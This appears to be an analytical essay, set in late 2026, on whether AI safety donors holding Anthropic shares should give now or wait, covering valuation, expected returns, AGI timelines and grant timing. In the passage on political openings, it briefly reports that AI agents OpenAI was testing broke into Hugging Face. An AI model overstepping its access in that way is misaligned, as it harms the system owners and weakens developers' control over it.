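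Professional investors didn't foresee how far Anthropic's share price would rise either. In Mint's *Anthropic's IPO is a win for venture*, a partner at the investment firm Iconiq says the firm turned down the March 2025 round and changed its mind two months later. Some well-known Silicon Valley firms had been put off by how much capital the business needed. Sequoia also passed at lower prices and first invested when the company was worth $380 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital's playbook*. The bankruptcy estate of the crypto exchange FTX sold a stake for about $1.3 billion. At the offer price, that stake would be worth $37 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic's $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*.

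According to Protos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president, sold shares in the April 2026 tender offer at $25.91 each. A month later investors paid $58.90. The Amodeis may have wanted cash or a more balanced portfolio, and the tender price came from an earlier round. But if people who saw the sales figures first sold at less than half of the next price, a donor who did the same in 2025 did not make an obvious mistake.

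Anthropic's size also makes its past growth harder to repeat. It could grow 15-fold from $61.5 billion and still be worth less than Apple, but another 15-fold rise from the listing would make it worth about $22 trillion. Apple, the most valuable company in the S&P 500, was worth $5.1 trillion on the day Anthropic listed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. The world's output last year was $118 trillion.

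### The case for high returns from here

The boldest forecast comes from a forum post of March 2026, whose writer expected Anthropic shares to grow about 80% a year on average, with very large swings. The writer thought the company would be worth $600 billion if its shares traded freely and about $900 billion by the end of the year. In November, investors bought shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The writer was right to be optimistic, but one good year can't confirm a forecast of average growth, and the writer called the numbers quick guesses. The writer also reported that their AI portfolio had returned about 65% a year for five years, a period that includes most of the AI boom.

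If Anthropic's value grew 80% in one year, it would rise from $1.5 trillion to $2.7 trillion, still less than Microsoft's. Three such years would take it to $8.7 trillion, and five to $28 trillion. At 25 times profits, a company worth $28 trillion would need to earn $1.1 trillion a year, about 14 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October.

A share with an average yearly return of 80% can also have a mediocre typical year, because a few enormous gains raise the average. Volatility measures how widely a share's yearly returns spread. In the standard model of share prices, a share with an average return of 80% and a volatility of 70% has a median return of 41%, so half of all outcomes are worse than that. If volatility is 100%, the median return is only 9%.

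#### Revenue growth

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It reached $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. If that growth continued for even one more year, the current share price would look cheap.

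Growth has slowed, though. Sales rose by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and by 45% from the second to the third. thezvi blames a period when Anthropic's models competed poorly with OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again. An analyst at GF Securities, quoted in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, estimated that annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) could rise from $81 billion at the end of October to about $89 billion in December. That would be growth of 10% in two months, or about 77% a year, which is still very fast but far below the earlier pace.

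Buyers had already paid for much of this growth. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that the listing valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. If sales double in a year and investors then pay 20 times sales, the company's value doesn't change, and the price per share falls slightly because of new stock. The multiple has fallen before, from roughly 60 times annualised revenue in early 2025 to about 18 times at the listing. Holders still made large gains because revenue grew fast enough to more than make up for the lower multiple.

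Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term spending commitments at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. Five customers provide a quarter of its revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and it may want to give up some of those sales. These customers probably included rival labs that train their own models on Claude's answers.

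#### Staff who won't sell

Whether staff hold or sell their shares is weak evidence about the right price, since people may hold to postpone tax or sell to buy a house. Some holders are encouraged when colleagues refuse to sell, because staff see the products and the sales figures before anyone else does. But staff sold billions of dollars of shares in the 2026 tender offer, even though company rules limited sales before the listing. On 27 November, after the listing, the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Reaches New 1-Year High*.

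#### Whether investors underprice transformative AI

The more serious argument is that if AI systems come to do a large part of the world's paid work, the companies that own the best ones could be worth many times what any company is worth today. Donors who expect this within a few years, and who think most investors don't, have a reason to expect high returns that doesn't depend on past share prices.

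Economists have looked for signs of such expectations in interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people who expect to be much richer soon will save less and borrow more, and that people who expect AI to kill them will also save less. Both beliefs should push up long-term interest rates after inflation, which were low when the three first made the argument in 2023. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall after a release, whereas growing belief in an AI-driven boom should have raised them.

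This is decent evidence that bond investors did not expect transformative AI. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic shares are cheap at $1.5 trillion, because the people who bought them must already have expected AI to have dramatic effects. In its prospectus, which every buyer could read, Anthropic quotes an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and adds that this is probably too low.

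Shareholders might also miss out on the gains. Competition from cheaper open models could erode the labs' profits, and Congress could regulate or tax the labs. Anthropic itself could dilute its shareholders. Mint reports that for each further 50% rise in the share price, the board may add up to another 2% to the holdings of the company's public benefit subsidiary. A tenfold rise would allow five such additions.

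Suppose that in four years Anthropic is worth either $15 trillion, ten times its listing value, or the same as at the listing. If the chance of the tenfold rise is 20%, the shares will be worth 2.8 times as much on average, a return of about 29% a year. If the chance is 40%, they will be worth 4.6 times as much on average, or about 46% a year, which is almost the break-even return in the worked case. So a donor would have to put the chance of a $15 trillion Anthropic at about 40% to break even by holding her shares. That outcome requires transformative AI to come quickly, Anthropic to be among the winners, and shareholders to keep the proceeds.

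### The efficient-market reply

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, the price of a widely traded share already reflects what the public knows. Everyone who traded Anthropic in December could read its revenue figures and the same essays about transformative AI. If the shares were bound to return 80%, people would buy them until the price was too high for that. Someone who accepts this view might expect roughly 10% to 15% a year from a share as risky as Anthropic's, which passes the break-even test only when too-late risk and the yearly fall in the value of grants are both small.

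The hypothesis fitted Anthropic badly before November because the company chose its buyers and nobody could easily bet against it. It still fits imperfectly. Roughly a tenth of the shares were free to trade in early December, so a fairly small group of enthusiasts could set the price, and sceptics could borrow few shares to sell short. Both conditions tend to make a price too high. Index funds also have to buy the stock whatever their managers think of it. Intropic, a firm that tracks index funds, estimated that they could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to The Korea Times. Intropic presumably meant 30% of the shares available to trade.

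The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the data firm PitchBook valued the shares at $79 before trading began. It also reports that PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, because so much stock comes out of lock-up then. The release dates are public, so in an efficient market the price would already reflect them.

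Analysts at banks and research firms are more hopeful. Their price targets, usually for about a year ahead, run from HSBC's $90 to Arete's $300. The average is $144.38, according to MarketBeat, whose articles are automated. That is only 18% above the record price of 3 December, compared with the 47% rise in the worked case. Arete and Singular Research, whose target is $181.90, do expect a rise at least that large.

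A donor without her own view on transformative AI should therefore use about 10% to 15% for r. A donor who thinks a tenfold rise has a one-in-five chance can justify about 30%. To justify a figure near 80%, a donor would now have to argue that Anthropic is still badly underpriced even though its price has more than doubled since March, and the forum post did not make that argument.

### How far shares can fall

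Anthropic's share price swung widely in its first two weeks on the Nasdaq. The shares opened at $111.50, touched $115.10 and closed the first day at $97.17. The next day they were trading at $87.28. They first fell below the offer price on 24 November and reached a low of $73.85 the day after, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They then recovered, rising 15.9% on 30 November to $106.45 and reaching a record $122.18 three days later.

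The engineer's 100,000 shares were worth $11.5 million at the first day's high, $7.4 million at the low six days later and $12.2 million on 3 December. The founders' pledged shares rose from about $100 billion at the low to $166 billion at the record. A grant budget based on the share price would have needed several revisions in that fortnight.

Much of the early fall had little to do with Anthropic. The Nasdaq had already dropped more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On the day of the listing the S&P 500 lost 2%, its sixth fall in a row, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that all 11 of its sectors fell. The next day Nvidia fell about 6%, and the chip companies AMD and Marvell each fell more than 8%. Investors doubted that spending on AI would pay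 off soon enough, and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive had worried them further. A donor who had swapped some of her Anthropic shares for Nvidia shares to spread her risk would have lost money on both.

All 12 of the biggest US listings since 2008 fell below their first traded price within a year, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO*. This is weak evidence that large listings do badly, because almost any volatile share will dip below its starting price at some point in a year, even if it ends the year much higher. Anthropic fell below its first traded price on its first day and was above it two weeks later. SpaceX, which listed in June, has fallen about 7% since its first close, from $2.1 trillion to roughly $1.95 trillion.

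Facebook's shares sold at $38 when it listed in May 2012, fell below $18 by early September, and did not return to $38 until the summer of 2013. Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook wealth later made him one of the largest donors in AI safety, could wait for the price to recover, but a group that needed his money to pay salaries in the autumn of 2012 could not have. For a donor who expects transformative AI around 2030, a recovery that takes three years may come too late.

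Most shares never recover as Facebook's did. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) found that four in seven US shares since 1926 earned less over their lifetimes than one-month government debt. The best-performing 4% of companies accounted for all of the stock market's net gain over that debt. Many of the losers were small, and a company with $33 billion of revenue in nine months is unlikely to vanish. Still, a few huge winners pull the average far above the typical result, and a donor who holds shares in one company is relying on it being in the 4%.

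### When a loss outweighs an equal gain

A share that is equally likely to double or halve over the next year has an expected gain of 25%, because a dollar becomes either $2 or 50 cents, which averages $1.25. Its expected logarithmic return is zero, because a halving cancels a doubling. Someone who took this bet every year would most often end up about where she started, though a few lucky people would become very rich.

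Logarithms are the right measure for a whole field when η is 1, because the good done by each extra dollar then adds up to the logarithm of the field's total funding. Going from $500 million to $1 billion therefore does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. If the safety field's entire $1 billion budget came from this one share, doubling its price would add as much good as halving it would remove. The extra billion would go to the next-best projects, while the missing half billion would come out of existing teams, some of which took years to assemble.

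The result depends on η. The table gives the certain change in the field's budget that would be as good as taking the bet.

| η | Certain change as good as the bet |
|---|---|
| 0 | +25% |
| 0.5 | +12.5% |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | −20% |

The 25% average return would be all the engineer needed to consider if the other donors held something else, because her own gifts are too small to change how much good a dollar does. If everyone's money is in the same share and it doubles, her dollar becomes $2, but each dollar does half as much good because the field has twice as much money. If the share halves, she has 50 cents, and each cent does twice as much good. Either way, she achieves what a dollar would achieve today. Had she sold at the start and kept the cash, her dollar would have done half as much good in the boom and twice as much in the slump. That averages 1.25 times as much good as a dollar does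 today, so cash that earns nothing would do more good on average than a share with a 25% expected return.

This changes when the share pays for only part of the field. With these odds and η at 1, cash and shares are equally good when exactly half of the field's money depends on the share. She should keep the shares if less than half does and sell if more does. Better odds raise this limit. If the share either triples or halves, its expected gain is 75%, close to the forum writer's 80%, and the limit rises to three-quarters.

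The forum writer also made a quick guess that a supermajority of the wealth of longtermist donors, who give mainly to protect the long-term future and fund much of AI safety, was in Anthropic shares. Although the writer expected 80% a year, they thought these donors would do better with less Anthropic and more of other assets. The arithmetic above shows that the two opinions are consistent.

The limit applies to the money that will fund safety work in a given year, and nobody has published what part of it depends on lab shares. That part was probably small in 2025, when staff could sell little and much of the field's funding came from fortunes made elsewhere. It should grow quickly from the spring of 2027, as holders become free to sell the Anthropic stock they have pledged. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is in a different company, but if investors lose faith in AI, both stocks will probably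 fall together. Each donor who sells in early 2027 makes the field less dependent on lab shares, which reduces the problem for the other donors.

### Whether lab shares pay when money is most needed

The covariance between returns and the value of grants could be positive or negative. The argument for a positive one is known as mission-correlated investing, which means holding assets that pay the most in futures where a donor's cause most needs money. Economist Brigitte Roth Tran's *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* applies a version of it to charitable endowments. A foundation that fights pollution may do well to own shares in polluters, because it will be richest when pollution is worst.

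An AI safety donor can hedge against rapid AI progress by owning shares in the labs. If AI advances quickly, Anthropic's revenue and share price will probably rise sharply, and there will be more dangerous systems to study and less time to study them. Safety groups will also have to pay more because they compete with the labs for the same engineers, so a donor who holds cash could fund fewer people each year. If AI disappoints, a donor who owns shares will lose money, but that is also when she will need it least.

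Safety measures can also lower the share price. In late November, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security. MarketBeat listed the delay as bad news for the shares, although they rose 15.9% on the day of publication. If governments made every lab slow down, shareholders would probably lose money, but the world would have more time to prepare.

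But Anthropic's share price depends on how well Anthropic does, which can differ from how fast AI advances. In the third quarter of 2026, the company lost ground while OpenAI's models impressed users. If a rival pulled far ahead, the engineer's shares could fall even while AI advanced faster than ever. A broad holding of AI companies tracks the speed of AI better because it gains whichever company wins.

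A serious accident would also break the link between share prices and the need for grants. If an AI system caused a disaster, investors would probably sell lab shares quickly, fearing lawsuits and new laws. Governments might then be willing to pass safety rules they had refused for years, and groups able to draft those rules would need money within weeks. Donors with all their wealth in lab shares would all be at their poorest at that point.

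So a fall in Anthropic's share price coincides with a lower need for safety money only when disappointing progress across the industry causes it. Even then the field suffers, because groups that lose several donors in the same quarter close and don't reopen when the shares recover. Being rich in a fast boom helps only if late money can still buy something useful, which is a guess. The harm from donors holding the same shares requires only that Anthropic's price fall, as it did in its first week of trading.

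The negative covariance deserves more weight when a donor's colleagues hold the same stock. A donor who holds Anthropic shares while most of her field relies on other money could reasonably give it less. If a donor whose colleagues also hold Anthropic stock still wants to bet on fast AI, she can sell hers and buy shares in a range of AI companies. She would still lose money in an industry-wide slump, but she would depend less on the company that also pays her salary. Options contracts can limit a loss without a sale, though companies often forbid staff to use them.

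## What a safety grant buys as transformative AI approaches

To run the break-even test, a donor who expects Anthropic shares to return 15% or 30% a year also needs h, the risk of giving too late, and d, the yearly fall in the value of grants. Both depend on when transformative AI arrives and how long safety groups need to prepare for it.

### Turning a forecast into a yearly risk

Most forecasters give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The easiest conversion assumes the same risk every year. If the median is n years away, the chance of getting through n years without the event is one half, so (1 − h)^n = 0.5 and

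h = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

If someone's median date for transformative AI is five years away, h is 13%. The worked case uses 15%, which fits someone who, at the start of 2027, has a median of spring 2031.

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier labs, expected it within one to four years of early 2026. A donor who agrees might choose the end of 2028 as her median date for AGI.

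In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To count, a single system must pass a long conversation test with suspicious judges and assemble a model car from written instructions, among other tasks. The median for "weakly general AI", which requires no physical skill, was August 2028.

The slowest of the three forecasts comes from experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. They gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, AI will outperform a top-10% professional in every job that is mainly not physical. Assuming that happens, their median date for it was 2050.

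| View | Median | Same risk every year | Rising risk, grant works at once | Rising risk, grant takes two years to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: some lab leaders | End of 2028 | 29% | 16% | 58% |
| Middle: Metaculus | October 2032 | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Slow: Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | 3% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The figures are for a donor who decides at the start of 2027 whether to hold for one more year. In the last two columns, the medians are the same but the risk starts near zero and climbs steadily, which is closer to how most people imagine AI arriving. The slow view's 3% falls to about 2% after allowing for the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

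The two-year column differs so much because the lead time changes which year's risk counts. If a grant needs two years to have any effect, money granted in January 2027 starts to help in January 2029, and money held for a year starts to help in January 2030. By waiting, the donor gives up the grant's effect in futures where AI arrives during 2029. Her h is therefore the risk for 2029, given that AI hasn't arrived earlier, which is 58% on the fast view. If the risk were the same every year, the lead time would not affect h.

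Few donors are sure of one forecast. Suppose the engineer gives the middle view a weight of one half and the other two a quarter each. If the risk within each view is constant, her h for 2027 is about 14%. If nothing has happened by 2030, she should trust the fast view less, which lowers her h for that year to about 11%.

A small change in a near median can raise h more than a large change in a distant one. Moving the slow median 15 years earlier, to 2035, raises h from 3% to 8%, while moving the middle median four years earlier, to the end of 2028, raises it from 11% to 29%. Shifts of this size are normal. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. The wording of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, and nobody has a record of resolved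 AGI forecasts to check any of the methods against.

### How long a grant takes to have an effect

The money from the engineer's main sale could reach a grantee by August 2027. If the grantee then advertises two research posts and chooses people in October, the new hires could leave their old jobs and start in January 2028. They might produce something useful by that summer, about a year after the money arrived. One unofficial estimate is that a large funder's decision can add three to six months.

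A student who hears about AI safety in 2027 may need several years of training before doing independent research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, compares three dates for full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Outreach to school and university students is worth much less if automation comes in 2027 than if it comes on either later date. So is building a safety community in China, and so is backing candidates for state office, who need time to rise to more powerful jobs. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are worth most if full automation comes soon. A donor can therefore have a different h for each grant.

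Elections also set deadlines for political giving. The US midterms on 3 November 2026 came before Anthropic staff could sell any shares on the Nasdaq. The next federal elections are in November 2028, and campaigns and advocacy groups will do much of their hiring in 2027. A gift in summer 2027 can still pay for that hiring. By October 2028 it will mostly be too late, although a gift then might help a group that wants to influence the new Congress in 2029.

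Direct gifts to candidates are the clearest example of giving with a deadline. US law capped them at $7,000 per donor for the 2026 elections, and donors can't carry unused amounts over to 2028. The gifts must come from personal cash because donor-advised funds can't make them. Each is tiny beside the engineer's $4 million, but a thousand donors who each give the maximum can help a candidate in a way that one rich donor legally can't.

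Some political opportunities open suddenly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington, but at least six came to ask what to do.

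Soares could use that week because he already had the contacts, the arguments and a published book. A donor who decided that week to fund a new policy group would have had nobody to send. This supports funding such groups before anyone knows when lawmakers will want them. Political chances can also grow, since lawmakers were far easier to reach by October 2026 than in the spring.

### Whether a 2026 dollar buys more than a 2028 dollar

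An essay from May 2026 claims that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't. It urges individual donors to give quickly, back untested groups, give up a tax deduction to fund lobbying, and support public campaigns under their own names. The writer was highly confident that donors should give early but less sure how much it matters. The writer works on AI safety communications, policy and training, and so may benefit from such gifts.

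The essay gives no figure for the loss. If a 2028 dollar did half as much good as a 2026 dollar, d would be 29% a year, and if it did 90% as much, d would be 5%. Either rate would fit the essay's claim, so its evidence has to show which is closer to the truth.

Its political dates are real, but they favour 2026 less than the writer supposed. Carol N puts total spending on the 2026 US elections at $20 billion and expects more in 2028. If safety advocates want to influence who governs when transformative AI arrives, 2027 may be a better year to start than 2026 was. Money that arrives in late 2028 risks being too late.

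The essay also predicted that the new fortunes would be slow to reach the field, and it treated an Anthropic listing as distant. Anthropic listed six months later, but the prediction of slow giving has held up better. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion without a deadline. The essay also cites a report that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held several hundred million dollars and paid out only about $30 million in 2025. If that report is right, a wealthy funder close to the field can go years without paying many salaries, and a donor who decides quickly can fund work that richer funders don't.

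Other claims rest on one example or none. To show the power of setting an agenda early, the writer cites *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that spread the idea of an AI race between countries. One person's essay is weak evidence about what large grants buy. The writer also claims that new policy groups need years to earn trust, which is plausible, but doesn't compare groups founded at different times.

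The most useful claim for the engineer is that big funders tend to expand existing groups. If so, a $200,000 gift to a new group in 2027 may determine whether a large foundation has a group to expand in 2029. That gift can do far more than its size suggests, but she can't make it if she waits until 2029. This reasoning applies only to a few early grants, so it isn't a reason to hurry with the rest of her money.

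Several of the essay's other points are about who should give. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without damaging its independence, and a gift from an Anthropic employee might raise a similar question. Waiting a year doesn't affect this.

### Why early grants help in more futures

A grant in 2027 can help whether transformative AI arrives in 2029 or 2045, as long as its results last, but a grant in 2032 can help only if transformative AI arrives after 2032. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the University of Oxford, pointed out that each extra piece of work also counts for more if AI comes early, because less total work will have been done on the problem.

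Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work on AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years ahead. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even roughly, and that the chance of solving it therefore rises with the logarithm of the resources spent. This is the η = 1 case of diminishing returns. The value of early-AI work relative to later-AI work is then the product of three ratios:

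- how likely early AI is compared with later AI (0.22);
- how well today's work fits each case (1.5 times better for early AI, because people can see nearer problems more clearly);
- how much more work the later problem will receive in total (10 times).

The numbers are median guesses by researchers at his institute, and their product is about 3.3. By this estimate, work on early AI is about three times as valuable as work on later AI, although the researchers thought early AI much less likely. Their guesses for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt also tried a version in which work today attracts more work later, and in that version work on later AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. The guesses are 11 years old, but a donor can substitute her own.

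h changes for the same reason. Suppose there is a 15% chance that AI arrives before the engineer could grant the money she holds, and that a grant today would do three times as much good in that future as in the others. Giving now is worth 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 = 1.30. Holding is worth 0.85, or 35% less, so her effective h is 35%. But if AI arrives so soon that most grants have no time to work, a grant today might do only half as much good in that future as in the others, and her h falls to 8%.

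Forethought's note is closer to the second case for donors. MacAskill and Taylor think that someone who can do safety research immediately probably has the most influence if AI comes soon, while money has more influence if AI takes longer, because few groups could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. They also estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research is automated around 2035 than around 2027, mainly because a fast arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. A person would therefore have to expect to reduce takeover risk by 30% to 50% more in the 2027 case to prefer working on it. These figures are rough, and the preference for 2035 is weaker for a donor who gives $4 million to groups that are short of money now.

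In *broad timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replies that work aimed at an early arrival of transformative AI should remain useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at a late arrival is less likely to be useful if AI comes early. For example, a tool for monitoring today's AI agents would probably still help train people and shape rules in 2035, but a recruitment scheme for schoolchildren would do nothing if transformative AI arrived in 2028.

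MacAskill and Taylor say that shares in the leading AI companies pay most if AI comes soon, since a longer wait leaves time for a slump or for rivals to overtake them. Shareholders would then have the least time to spend the gains, which supports Eth and Perez's view that the covariance is negative.

A crash would tend to do the opposite, making donors poorer but giving them more time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely frontier labs are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance "not that low" and relayed Claude's estimate of 10%. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth less in that world. Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifund, replies with a scenario in which the government shuts down Anthropic and favours a rival, without slowing AI at all. Anthropic shareholders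 would then be both poorer and short of time.

### MacAskill's case for waiting

MacAskill thinks large donors should still fund the good opportunities that exist today, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N quotes his explanation from the podcast, where he divides philanthropy into ordinary grants, investing to give more later, and spending now to be able to give faster and better at the crucial moment. He thinks the last kind "will often actually look the best". But hundreds of millions a year is small compared with most of the wealth at stake, and he would save the rest for the intelligence explosion.

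His main reason is that money could then buy labour directly. Today a donor who wants 100 more safety researchers must find and train them. According to Forethought's note, once an AI system can do the job, a donor could "employ" as many equally skilled copies as she can pay for, with no hiring costs. In the podcast he and Davidson suggest using these AI researchers to work on defences against engineered diseases, computer security, AI interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and neglected parts of philosophy. They also expect prices to shift so quickly that donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

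Late donors would also know more. By 2030 it may be clear whether AI systems deceive their developers, which monitoring methods fail and which governments are willing to act. Cotton-Barratt guesses a ratio of 1.5 for this effect, which is small compared with the other ratios in his model. But this ratio compares today's work on two dates, so it may understate how much a donor could learn by watching real systems for five years.

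Recent results in mathematics are the most striking sign that research could become cheap. Zvi's *AI #189* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of its most expensive computing per problem. His *AI #196* reports that in late November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

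Safety research is harder to automate because it often lacks such a check. If an AI system proposes a way to keep a more powerful system honest, people can test it on today's models, but the test that matters must wait until the more powerful system exists. A researcher who relied on AI for such work would also have to trust that AI. Some safety work, such as finding security holes or detecting a known kind of deception, can be scored clearly and could become cheap early.

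During an intelligence explosion, the labs would want every chip they could get for their own research, so computing might be very expensive just when safety groups wanted it. The labs might also keep their best systems for themselves. Donors could try to reserve computing or access to those systems in advance, spending money now to give better later.

The two halves of MacAskill's argument also depend on different futures. If AI came quickly, lab shares would probably return 10 or 100 times the money, but according to the note, there would be little time to use AI systems as researchers before they became superintelligent (far more capable than people). If progress were slower, donors might get several years of useful AI labour, but today's leading labs would be less likely to have produced such large returns. A donor who waits needs the shares to grow fast and the intelligence explosion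 that follows to be slow.

### The reply to MacAskill

Three of the objections in Carol N's reply are about time. New groups need years to find out what works and to earn trust, and more money later doesn't shorten that. Donors also need practice, because the results of one round of grants improve the next. And she doubts that ordinary good grants differ much from grants that prepare for later giving, since funding a group now enables it to use more money later. If she is right, the kind of spending MacAskill favours most covers much of what she wants donors to do now.

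MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually let an aligned AI, one that reliably does what people intend, run a foundation. Carol N's sharpest objection is that giving hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. For a donor who wants to prevent a takeover, the plan relies on trustworthy AI before anyone has shown how to build it. It works better for a donor who expects alignment to be solved and worries about what comes next.

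A commenter under the reply, Denkenberger, added examples of work that more computing power can't speed up. Growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building a pilot factory both take seasons. He thinks the risk of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher close to AGI, so these preparations have to be finished before then.

MacAskill didn't answer in that discussion. He returned to the subject with Taylor in October 2026, in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, an episode about buying AI labour during the intelligence explosion and using money afterwards. They also discuss why wealthy people should hand much of their giving to others, which would help with slow decisions but doesn't address the point about calendar time. MacAskill had already partly conceded that point in earlier work with Moorhouse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*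 (2025) discusses problems that arise too early to leave to superintelligent AI, and opportunities that close before it exists.

### Whether money keeps its use afterwards

The forecasts are about when certain systems will arrive, but a donor's money may still do good after that. Let p be the yearly chance of arrival, and u the ratio of the good a dollar does after arrival to the good it does before. The expected yearly loss from waiting due to arrival is then h = p × (1 − u). On the middle view with constant risk, p is 11%. If money becomes useless on arrival, h is 11%. If it keeps half its value, h is about 6%. If it does twice as much good afterwards, as MacAskill's argument might imply, h is −11%, which favors waiting.

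If AI causes a catastrophe, u is zero, and on Mowshowitz's view it is close to zero even if things go well. Between those extremes, money might still help prevent a few people from taking control. In the podcast, MacAskill and Davidson discuss another possible use, making sure that superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice reaches more than a small elite. They also suggest that donors irrevocably transfer money to independent foundations with fixed constitutions, in case the donors' own values drift while they wait.

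Most of those uses are not safety grants as the engineer means them. Her grants are meant to reduce risks before or during the arrival of very powerful AI, so a u between 0 and 0.3 seems fair for her. Her u might be higher if the first systems that meet a forecaster's definition are only modestly better than today's and the dangerous ones come years later. Governments could also tax or take over the labs, which would leave a shareholder with much less money, though it would still have uses.

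### Ranges for h and d

The evidence for d is much weaker than for h, because nobody has measured how the value of safety grants changes from year to year. A donor can still estimate d by looking at each type of grant separately. Suppose that between mid-2027 and mid-2028, policy grants lose 40% of their value because campaigns have already hired, training grants lose 10% because the best groups have lost a year of growth, and research grants become 5% more productive because AI tools improve. If she splits her money equally among the three, d is (40 + 10 − 5) ÷ 3 = 15%. Any loss from AI arriving before trainees are ready belongs in h, so including it in d would count it twice.

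| View | h | d | Break-even return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast arrival, money mostly useless afterwards | 20% to 60% | 10% to 25% | 39% to 233% |
| Middle | 5% to 15% | 0% to 20% | 5% to 47% |
| Slow | 1% to 5% | −5% to 10% | −4% to 17% |
| MacAskill: most good comes during the explosion | 3% to 10% | −25% to 0% | −18% to 11% |

These ranges leave out crowding by new donors, which would raise d. For the first three views, the ranges for h follow the earlier table, with some allowance for other events that could make her money useless, such as new legal limits on the groups she funds. The middle view's low end is above the table's 2% because a risk that starts near zero in 2027 is hard to reconcile with how fast AI improved in 2026. MacAskill's h uses the middle and fast dates and a loss of between a quarter and a third of a dollar's value when transformative AI arrives. His negative d means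 that grants improve each year, and the bottom of his range for d depends on AI labour being cheap, available to outsiders and good at safety work.

The worked case uses an h of 15% and a d of 20%, the highest figures in the middle view. A donor who accepts that view but is mainly considering research grants, where better tools help, could reasonably use an h of 8% and a d of 5%, which gives a break-even return of 14%. The same donor should use figures near the top of the middle view for a new policy group before the 2028 elections.

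Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events would force a change of plan. Their examples are AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Either event would give the engineer reason to shift weight from the slow and middle views to the fast one. If she waits for the 50% mark to act, Anthropic's trading windows could mean that a grantee gets the money half a year later, so she would do better to set a lower threshold.

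## How much money the safety field can absorb

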